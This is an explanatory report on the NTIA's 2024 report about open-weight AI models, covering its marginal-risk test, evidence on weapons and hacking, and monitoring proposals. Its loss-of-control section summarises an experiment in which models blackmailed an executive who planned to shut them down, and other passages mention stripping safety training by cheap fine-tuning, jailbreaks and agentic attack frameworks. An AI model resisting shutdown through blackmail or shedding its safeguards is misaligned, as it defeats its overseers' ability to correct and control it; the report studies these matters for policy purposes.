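# The NTIA's 2024 Report on Open-Weight AI Models and Its International Dimension

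## What the NTIA was asked to do and what releasing weights changes

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised the President on whether the government should restrict the public release of powerful AI models' weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for later models. It recommended that the government leave developers free to publish weights for now, monitor the risks, and keep the ability to restrict releases later.

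The NTIA is the executive branch agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes concern broadband access and radio spectrum. Its report is advisory and imposed no new duties on developers who release weights. To restrict releases, the government would have had to use powers it already held, such as those over exports, or get new ones from Congress. The NTIA did not examine the question of legal authority in detail.

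### The mandate and the consultation

The task came from Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), acknowledges that making weights widely available can bring both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks". Its one example of a risk is the removal of a model's safeguards. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of people altering the models, the benefits to research (including AI safety research), and possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing both. Biden also required consultation with the Secretary of State, so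 the work involved foreign policy from the start. The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

The NTIA opened the public consultation in February 2024 with a request for comment, a formal notice inviting anyone to answer a list of questions by 27 March. The Federal Register (2024) notice has nine numbered questions, most with several parts, and many concern international issues. The agency asked whether state or non-state actors could use open weights to create new security risks, and how those risks compared with those of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. It asked what might go wrong if only some jurisdictions had access to open models. It also asked how the spread of such models could serve US national security, and how it might help or harm human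 rights outside the United States. Finally, it asked which countries mattered most as partners, what the United States should prioritize in working with them, and what it could learn from them.

The notice does not mention China. The agency came closest when it asked whether particular people or entities should not have access to open-weight models. The question is awkward because anyone can download open weights, so a developer that wants to exclude one group has to stop publishing them openly to everybody. The agency also made a foreign-policy case for openness in the background section, arguing that accessible models give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist authoritarian regimes.

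The NTIA (2024) announced in April that it had received 332 written comments, which remain public. They came from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and model developers with opposite business interests, including Meta, which publishes weights, and OpenAI, which defended access through a hosted service. The NTIA also held two public events, and wrote that its findings rested largely on what it heard. It published the report on 30 July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. The accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", a limit that a headline about the government backing open models could easily omit.

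### Weights and fine-tuning

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers those calculations use. During training, software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. People usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which in practice means weights, so a "70B" model has about 70 billion of them.

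Training is the expensive part. Meta reported that the larger of its two Llama 3 models of April 2024, with 70 billion parameters, took 6.4 million hours of processor time to train on a chip then at the top of the market. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense, as Meta pointed out. Users of a closed model avoid it too, but they never hold the weights. They send questions to a website or programming interface, and the developer's computers send back answers.

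Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data to adjust its weights for a particular use. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that was scarce in the original training data. Fine-tuning takes far less money, computing power and skill than training from scratch. When it announced its request for comment, the NTIA (2024) noted that this ease opens up new applications but can also let people remove safeguards. Users can also alter a model without new data, by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or deleting some parameters (pruning).

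### What changes on release

The NTIA identified three consequences of making weights widely available. One is that other people can customise the model in ways the developer never planned for. The agency worried mainly that they could remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse and run it without the filters. The NTIA cited work by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while keeping its performance.

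Closed models are vulnerable too. Users get around their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through its programming interface. But the developer of a closed model can respond by screening the data customers send or mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning. The NTIA judged that those measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. It thought developers might be able to weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before release, leaving less for anyone to unlock, but nobody yet understood well how different safeguards compared.

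A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over the model and can't see what people do with it. A company that runs a closed model can suspend accounts and look for patterns of abuse in the requests it receives, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. It can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take the files down, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to remove.

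The third consequence is that people can run the model on computers they own or rent. A hospital or bank can then use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, but a user with bad intentions gets the same privacy. The NTIA added that very large or heavily used models tend to need commercial data centres, so legal tools such as takedown requests may work better on them than on a small model that runs on a home computer.

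The NTIA wrote that releasing a model's weights, like putting any digital data on the internet, cannot feasibly be reversed. A rule on releases can therefore do the most while the weights are still private, and very little once thousands of people have copied them.

Before that point, openness is a matter of degree. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, give the weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages and check for problems at each one. In its request for comment, the NTIA acknowledged that "open" and "widely available" had no agreed meaning, and asked whether wide availability should be defined by the number of recipients, perhaps 10,000 or a million. Several commenters, including Google, replied that a simple choice between open and closed misses too much. The NTIA ultimately counted a model as open if its developer had released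 the weights to the public, by download or otherwise.

Licences can also restrict how released weights may be used. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and its terms prohibit military use and espionage. If Meta terminates the licence, the user must delete the weights, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing this. The NTIA observed that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

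### The definition and its size threshold

The President had asked only about dual-use foundation models, a term that the order defines in section 3. To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, generally without human labelling, and must be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". And it must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of such dangers:

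- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model with safeguards still meets the definition if it has the dangerous ability they are meant to block. This rule is sensible for open weights because $200 of fine-tuning could remove the safeguards.

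The NTIA wrote at length about the first two dangers but set aside the third, loss of control. In an endnote, it called this risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It added that open models raise special problems for control, because people can give them more permissions than the developer intended. The judgement about agents was reasonable in mid-2024, but later systems have made it outdated.

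The size requirement of "tens of billions" of parameters is inexact, and the NTIA used a cut-off of 10 billion. In practice, size largely determined which models counted as dual-use foundation models. The agency put Mixtral in that category, for example, while also writing that no existing model gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than a person could find on the internet. It admitted that many capable open-weight models fell below the cut-off and therefore outside its remit.

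The NTIA illustrated this with two Meta models. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024 after Biden had signed the order, had 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the definition. The older Llama 2 70B was large enough to meet it. The NTIA reported that Llama 3 8B did better on a number of benchmarks, citing a post on a software developers' blog. Meta's own figures support the claim for the versions tuned to follow instructions, which are the ones most people would use as chatbots.

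| Test (score in %) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 21.0 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 62.2 | 25.6 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics problems) | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 11.6 |

Meta also tested the base versions of both models, before any instruction tuning, and Llama 2 70B beat Llama 3 8B on ten of eleven tests. The base Llama 2 70B scored 69.7 on MMLU, well above the 52.9 of its tuned version, so at least some of Llama 3 8B's lead among the tuned versions seems to reflect how Meta tuned or tested the older model. Llama 2 13B, which is just over the NTIA's parameter threshold, is a fairer comparison, and the base version of Llama 3 8B beat it on nine of the eleven tests. Parameter count is still a poor guide to what a model can do, though the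 gain from one generation to the next was smaller than the table suggests.

Specialised models make the problem worse. Evo, which designs proteins, DNA and RNA, seemed to the NTIA to fit most of the definition, but it had only about 7 billion parameters, which put it below the threshold. Some other biological design tools had a few hundred million. People were already using image generators well below the threshold to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The agency covered these systems anyway, and said sufficiently capable biological tools belonged in the discussion whatever their size.

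Counting computation instead of parameters does not obviously solve this problem. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a separate part of the order, on reporting to the government, applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The NTIA asked commenters whether such a threshold would remain useful. The agency thought that numerical measures can pick out models for a closer look, and that better algorithms and chips will gradually make any fixed number obsolete.

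It is also unclear which way to move a threshold as the technology improves. If small models become more dangerous, the definition should widen to include them. But if training a powerful model becomes cheap, a wide definition may cover so many people that nobody can enforce it, and the NTIA acknowledged that this is a reason for a narrower one. US policy has since taken up a different term, "covered frontier model". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued that June, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as one.

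## Deciding whether to restrict open weights: the test, the finding and the response

Restricting open weights makes sense only if they add some danger that the restriction would remove. The NTIA called this added danger "marginal risk" and spent much of its report trying to judge how large it is.

### The marginal-risk test

To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

- It is greater for open dual-use foundation models than for closed ones.
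- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from weights that developers have yet to release, and goes beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

The NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. The third condition matters mainly for policies that would stop releases. The conditions were meant to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The NTIA added that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

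A telephone hoax from January 2024 shows how a risk can fail the first condition. Someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Since closed models could already produce such fakes, the NTIA doubted that the open models of the time made the problem of political deepfakes much worse.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out the marginal-risk approach in February 2024. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, but some worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. More than a dozen commenters, including Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, then urged the NTIA to think in terms of marginal risk.

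The original method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show a marginal risk, not that the six were wrong.

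Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. The NTIA's test is stricter because it required a risk to exceed every baseline at once. But it is looser about defences, which are covered by two of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps and none of the NTIA's three conditions. A risk could meet all three conditions even if ordinary spam filters handle it well.

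One example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made them with Photoshop long before generative AI, and later with face-swapping tools, which one Telegram bot used to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators add to the risk because a user can fine-tune one on photographs of a particular person and share the tuned model, which other people need little skill to use. The developer of a closed generator can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found a considerable marginal risk from open models. They thought it hopeless to stop the models from spreading, because many run on a phone or laptop, and more practical to target versions tuned for abuse and the sites that carry the images.

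The NTIA agreed that this risk exceeded the risk from closed models and from older technology, and called it a marginal risk. That label is doubtful under the agency's own conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models it blamed, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the agency's cut-off, so the danger is no greater for large models than for small ones. That model's weights are also already public. A ban on releasing new dual-use foundation models would therefore barely reduce the best-documented harm from open weights, and the NTIA listed this among its arguments against a ban.

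### Weapons

The NTIA's claim that no model gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet has surprisingly little support. Its endnote cites only a counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. The main experiment the agency cited on the subject was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a red-team study by the research organisation RAND. Participants played the attackers to test whether chatbots would help a group plan a biological attack.

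RAND recruited 15 groups. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, teams of three spent up to 80 hours writing an operational plan for one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges scored each plan on a nine-point scale for whether it could work. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without. RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk".

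The experiment had so few teams that a gap of 0.22 points is not evidence that the models hindered them, and it could have missed a modest benefit. A forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, quotes RAND's researchers conceding that their method was sensitive to the individuals on each team. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that this study and a similar one had too many limitations to be conclusive. The experiment also addresses only the second condition, because it compared models with the internet, not open models with closed ones.

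In its comment to the NTIA, the Johns Hopkins center had also pointed out that none of the small studies to date had tested models deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature, and that nobody had published an evaluation of what biological design tools would add. Less than a month after the release of Evo, the biological model mentioned earlier, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the center used the example to argue that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model cannot keep others from adding it. The NTIA noted, however, that information may not be the main obstacle for an attacker, who still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

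Closed models soon made the comparison with the internet look dated. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That is evidence about AI in general, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran something close to the NTIA's test on open weights in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. So gpt-oss added little risk compared with closed models or existing open ones, the first and third conditions of the NTIA's test. But OpenAI was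 judging its own product, and o3 came with safeguards and account monitoring that a downloaded model lacks. Developers have also released stronger open models since.

### Cyberattack

The evidence on hacking in 2024 was suggestive and mixed. The NTIA cited a report that criminals had used Meta's Llama 2 to help build a tool for stealing employees' login details. It also cited experiments in which AI agents broke into websites without human guidance, but those agents ran on closed models. Free attack tools such as Metasploit had been around for years, and the agency thought hackers might not bother to replace methods that already worked. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and called the overall marginal risk uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for one part of the problem, the automated search for software flaws.

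On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals originally built such software to test defences. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

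The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to attackers combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's own computers. Without knowing how many attackers used each source, nobody can say how much of the rise is due to open weights. If open models were unavailable, some attackers would switch to resold access. But a developer can find and close a resold account, and can do nothing about a downloaded model, so open weights probably add some risk.

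The second condition is harder to apply. The NCSC said the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness and give attackers no new capability, and that basic security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. The NTIA defined marginal risk by its magnitude, so a large increase in the number of ordinary attacks should count.

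Kapoor and colleagues also based their low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. But in early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

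KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC issued a further warning on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The agency linked the warning to progress in frontier (the most advanced) models, so it concerns AI in general. It would apply to open-weight models once they reach the same level, and the NTIA had expected open models to follow closed ones within months or years.

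### Loss of control

The NTIA set aside the danger of losing control of AI, calling it "as-yet speculative", because AI agents could do so little by themselves. The attacks of autumn 2026 show that agents can now do much more. But people chose the targets and started the software, so the attacks are not cases of lost control.

In laboratory experiments for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, a closed model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, did so in 79%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives, so the rates don't show how often they would do this in ordinary use. The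 results suggest that the tendency is common to current AI models in general and therefore fails the NTIA's first condition. Open weights would matter more after something had gone wrong, because no developer could shut down every copy.

### The three options

The NTIA compared three policies. The first was restriction, which could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, or compulsory staged release. The second was monitoring, in which the government would track risks and build the capacity to respond. The third was to leave the market alone, or to promote openness through subsidies and government purchasing.

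| Option | The NTIA's case for | The NTIA's case against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Makes it harder to adapt models for harm, especially models trained on biological data; may slow countries of concern | Hinders research, including safety research; may drive talent and investment abroad; misses small models; foreign developers may release anyway |
| Monitor | Gives the government time to build expertise; allows narrower responses; keeps the benefits of openness meanwhile | Costs public money; burdens companies, especially small ones; may expose trade secrets; may not reduce risk much if done badly |
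| Accept or promote openness | Burdens developers least; helps small businesses and academic researchers | Leaves the government less able to understand risks or respond; promotion could spread dangerous models further |

In the short run, the second and third options both leave developers free to publish, but they differ in what the government does. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so choosing to monitor would achieve little until someone built that capacity.

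Several commenters also objected to restriction on the grounds that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers the publication of weights. Mozilla relied on court rulings that treat source code, which people write and read, as expression. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) instead compared weights to object code, which computers run, and argued that people have a protected interest in publishing them. That comparison is more accurate but may help the case less, because programmers can learn ideas by reading source code and nobody reads billions of weights that way. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had argued in the online journal *Lawfare* that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The NTIA cited both sides in an endnote and did not choose between them. Even if the objection succeeded in court, it would not affect monitoring that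 relies on voluntary disclosure or the government's own tests.

### The finding

The NTIA found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient to conclude that restrictions were appropriate at the time or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It also could not say whether open models posed more marginal risks than marginal benefits overall. It therefore recommended monitoring, with the option of restricting certain classes of weights later if the government judged that the risks "sufficiently outweigh the benefits", a threshold it did not quantify.

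Since the evidence favoured neither side, the recommendation depended on who had the burden of proof. The NTIA in effect put it on supporters of restriction, because the US government has a long-standing policy of supporting wide access to digital technology and because a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question. A strong counterargument is that the government can lift a restriction but nobody can undo a release. The NTIA accepted that premise but thought restricting at once would do more harm.

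### The reception

The NTIA's publicity was more favorable to open models than its finding was. The NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and described its recommendations as "embracing openness", though it mentioned monitoring in the same sentence. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo repeated the phrase. The NTIA began its fact sheet by describing the advice as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

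Some of the coverage followed this lead. The headline of Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) presents a recommendation not to forbid releasing open weights as a recommendation to release them, although the article itself mentions how little the NTIA claimed to know about future models. FedScoop was more careful and reported that the government could eventually restrict access.

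Groups that favour openness were pleased with the report. The Open Technology Institute welcomed its attention to benefits for public safety, competition and research in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). The consumer group Public Knowledge highlighted the lack of evidence for restrictions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law praised the plan to monitor first and act later as ordinary risk management in *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*. Companies that work with open models had asked for a similar result in their comments that spring. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and the software company Databricks wanted developers to be free to release even the most advanced models.

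The consultation also contains the main objections from people worried about safety. Anthony Barrett, a risk analyst, wanted developers to give limited access first and publish weights only once they were confident they had the risks under control, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The NTIA's best reply is that outside researchers often need the weights to find the risks, and that nothing in its advice stops a developer from choosing to release in stages. The Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to prepare export controls on biologically capable models so that it could impose them quickly if necessary. Its position was close to the NTIA's because it did not ask for immediate controls, but it wanted a specific legal tool ready, whereas the NTIA offered only a general intention.

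The test's third condition is also open to criticism. Under it, the NTIA compared each release with the weights already public, so a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could pass every time while the total risk grew. Restricting the latest model would gain little once a near-equal was available, which is a reason to set a limit in advance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other gaps in their method. It takes no account of dangers that nobody has thought of and has no way to weigh risks against benefits, so they did not regard it as a complete guide to release decisions. The NTIA assessed benefits as well, but it did not find a way to weigh them against the risks.

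Supporters of openness had reason to be uneasy as well, because the government kept the option to restrict open models. A company that builds a product on them has to consider that later versions may never be released. Databricks told the NTIA that the biggest risks it saw were the harms a ban would do to productivity, science and competition. But the agency proposed no new powers over releases and wanted any future limits to be narrow. Promising never to restrict would also have required confidence about models that did not yet exist, and the NTIA had explained why nobody could have that confidence.

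## Monitoring open-weight models: the recommended procedure and what was carried out

The NTIA chose monitoring over restriction, but researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Their findings provide a baseline but can't show what the next release will add. Proof that a model is dangerous may therefore arrive only after its weights are public, when a restriction no longer works. The NTIA admitted that its report therefore offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, and that the problem could persist unless research and monitoring improved.

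### Closed models as an early warning

The NTIA proposed looking for leading indicators, measurements that warn of a capability before open-weight models have it. The main one is what the best closed models can do. If open models follow closed ones within months or years, as the NTIA expected, a government that tests closed models can see roughly what open models will later be able to do. The agency therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models that are ahead of open ones, and to require audits where it had the authority.

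The method works only if closed models reach a capability before open ones do. Evo, the biological model, was among the best of its kind when its developers published the weights, so there was no earlier closed model from which to anticipate its capabilities. The NTIA suggested comparing rates of progress to spot an open model that was about to overtake closed ones. It also conceded that testing cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model. Some of its proposed indicators are therefore social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy a dangerous material.

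### The three steps

The NTIA's recommended procedure starts with collecting evidence. Besides audits, the NTIA wanted the government to do its own research and to support outside researchers with grants and computing time. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, with public results where possible. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would have to consider a response but not necessarily adopt one.

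Next, officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones. That is roughly how long they have to decide. The agency listed ten factors for choosing which models to watch, including size, computing power, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, the range of tasks a model can do, its scores on particular tasks, and how many people use it. The agency did not weight the factors, because it thought their importance would vary from case to case.

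The last step is to act, once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The government could ban all public access to a model, allow access only through a hosted service, or require sites such as Hugging Face to keep certain weights off their platforms. The NTIA wanted significant evidence before the government imposed these restrictions. In many cases it expected measures that don't restrict the weights to be more effective, such as controls on physical materials, better phishing filters, or limits on access to datasets about weapons.

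### The decision matrix

In an appendix, the NTIA worked through one example, the risk that AI increases the number of people who could make a weapon. It used two indicators. One is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help. The other is how tightly the law controls the materials. Each has four levels, and each combination leads to a set of responses for officials to consider:

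| Source of the materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
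| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and closed-model access for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

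In the agency's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only licensed buyers can get the materials, it should do nothing. If the supplier is unregulated but the task takes a doctorate, the only option is to restrict the materials.

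In the table, a strict law on materials can replace a rule on models when the user has a master's degree, but restricting models is the only response for a hobbyist, even when the materials are heavily regulated. By this logic, the case for restricting weights is strongest when a model helps people without advanced training.

The matrix has a serious flaw as a guide to open weights. Neither indicator measures whether open models add to the danger from closed ones, and the "models" response covers both open and closed models. An official could arrive at a restriction by following the matrix without applying the marginal-risk test. The matrix also omits benefits, although the NTIA wanted officials to consider them.

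The agency offered the matrix only as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists in each field. The hardest part is still to decide how many test participants must succeed, and how reliably, before concluding that a model "enables" a person with a master's degree. RAND's experiment with 15 teams showed how little a small trial can settle. The NTIA also did not estimate a budget, set deadlines or name "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario," which would keep the risk files.

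### How long the runway is

In 2024, commenters gave the NTIA very different estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 18 months from benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI thought open models took 6 to 12 months to match OpenAI's, and longer in specialised fields. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was closing, from about 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. The GPT-2 figure is a poor example because OpenAI itself published that model's full weights within nine months of announcing it. Meta said there were too many variables to make a general estimate. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, thought the main obstacle was funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw at any time.

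Researchers now have a standard way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They take an open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two release dates. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) applied this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and found that it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. A short lag can still leave a sizeable gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model scored 60.

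The score depends heavily on which tests go into it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, but the index is imprecise for individual models. It gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. The error range of 148 to 159 included Epoch's score for GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models at the time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the results,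 giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the scale CAISI reports, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

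DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The difference seems to come from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hard hacking challenges, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and the answers can leak into its training data, so private tests are probably more reliable. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

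Hacking ability is a better basis for judging the runway than average ability, because hacking is one of the dangers the procedure is meant to catch. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model matched the hacking ability of a closed model released four months earlier, but the overall ability of one released six months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same gap since 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a later estimate.

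| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and closed models, overall | 3 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models since January, overall | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
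| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

These numbers don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the overall gap as widening slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while the British institute found the hacking gap narrowing. But all the estimates lie between about three and eight months, well short of the Center for AI Policy's 18. The NTIA took nine months to produce its report. If officials began a similar study when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, open models would probably have that ability before the study was finished. Testing closed models before release would give officials some extra time.

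Capabilities also reach small computers fairly quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The NTIA thought legal tools aimed at commercial data centres might work on very large models, but these tools may therefore be useful only for a limited time.

### What the government carried out

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA published its report. The agency had been counting on the order's requirement that some developers report their safety-test results, which it had cited as a start on collecting evidence. It had also wanted the government to continue the order's drive to hire AI specialists.

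The US AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, was renamed CAISI in June 2025. The following month, the administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models but left the decision to release them to developers. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks. In the NTIA's terms, the plan combines promoting openness with monitoring. The NTIA had also recommended monitoring alongside some support for open models.

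CAISI has since done a good part of the evaluation that the NTIA wanted. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and several more in 2026. For the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic.

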